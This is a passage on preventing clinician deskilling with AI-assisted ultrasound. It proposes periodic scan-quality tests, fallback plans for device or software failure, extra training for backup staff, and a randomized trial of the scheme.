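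A service could test each user every six months by having an expert rate ten scans done without the software, with eight usable scans needed to pass. A user who gets usable scans 90% of the time would pass 93% of these tests, while one whose rate has dropped to 60% would pass only 17%. The test would often miss a smaller decline, because a user at 80% would still pass about two-thirds of the time. Comparing how often users find disease would be even less sensitive. A service would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after a fall as large as the one in the Polish study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

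The clinic should also test bedside examination skills by having a colleague examine the same patient separately and compare findings. A user who fails needs supervised practice. She may be able to keep using the software in the meantime if her results with it are still good and a colleague can cover for her when it is off.

A plan for working without the tool should cover a broken probe, a flat battery, an expired licence and a decision by the service to withdraw the software. For each use, it should list which patients can wait, which need a referral that day and which treatments staff may start on the history and examination alone. A midwife can keep using due dates already on the antenatal cards, unless the service withdrew the tool because its dates were wrong. Staff should rehearse the plan by running an ordinary clinic session without the device. If the Polish result arose because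 doctors paid less attention when their usual help was missing, a rehearsal may be more useful than an occasional test, because staff would get used to working without help.

Each clinic, or group of small clinics, could give a few staff more training so that they can scan and read images without the software. They could take over difficult scans, teach colleagues and recognise some errors that a beginner would miss. A remote specialist would still need to review their work. The clinic should train about twice as many people as it needs, because half of the nurses who trained in PANACEA-HF did not go on to screen patients independently.

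Such staff would also need to scan enough patients to keep up their skills, and finding enough was a problem in rural Australia. Giving most of the scans to two people would help those two but leave the others with almost no practice, so a very small clinic may have to choose between having one person who scans well and several who scan poorly. If it chooses one, the failure plan also has to cover the weeks when that person is away.

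A health service with many clinics could test the whole scheme by introducing it at a random half of them. A year later, clinicians at all the clinics would take the same test with the software off. The researchers should also count how many fewer patients clinicians saw because of the extra practice.
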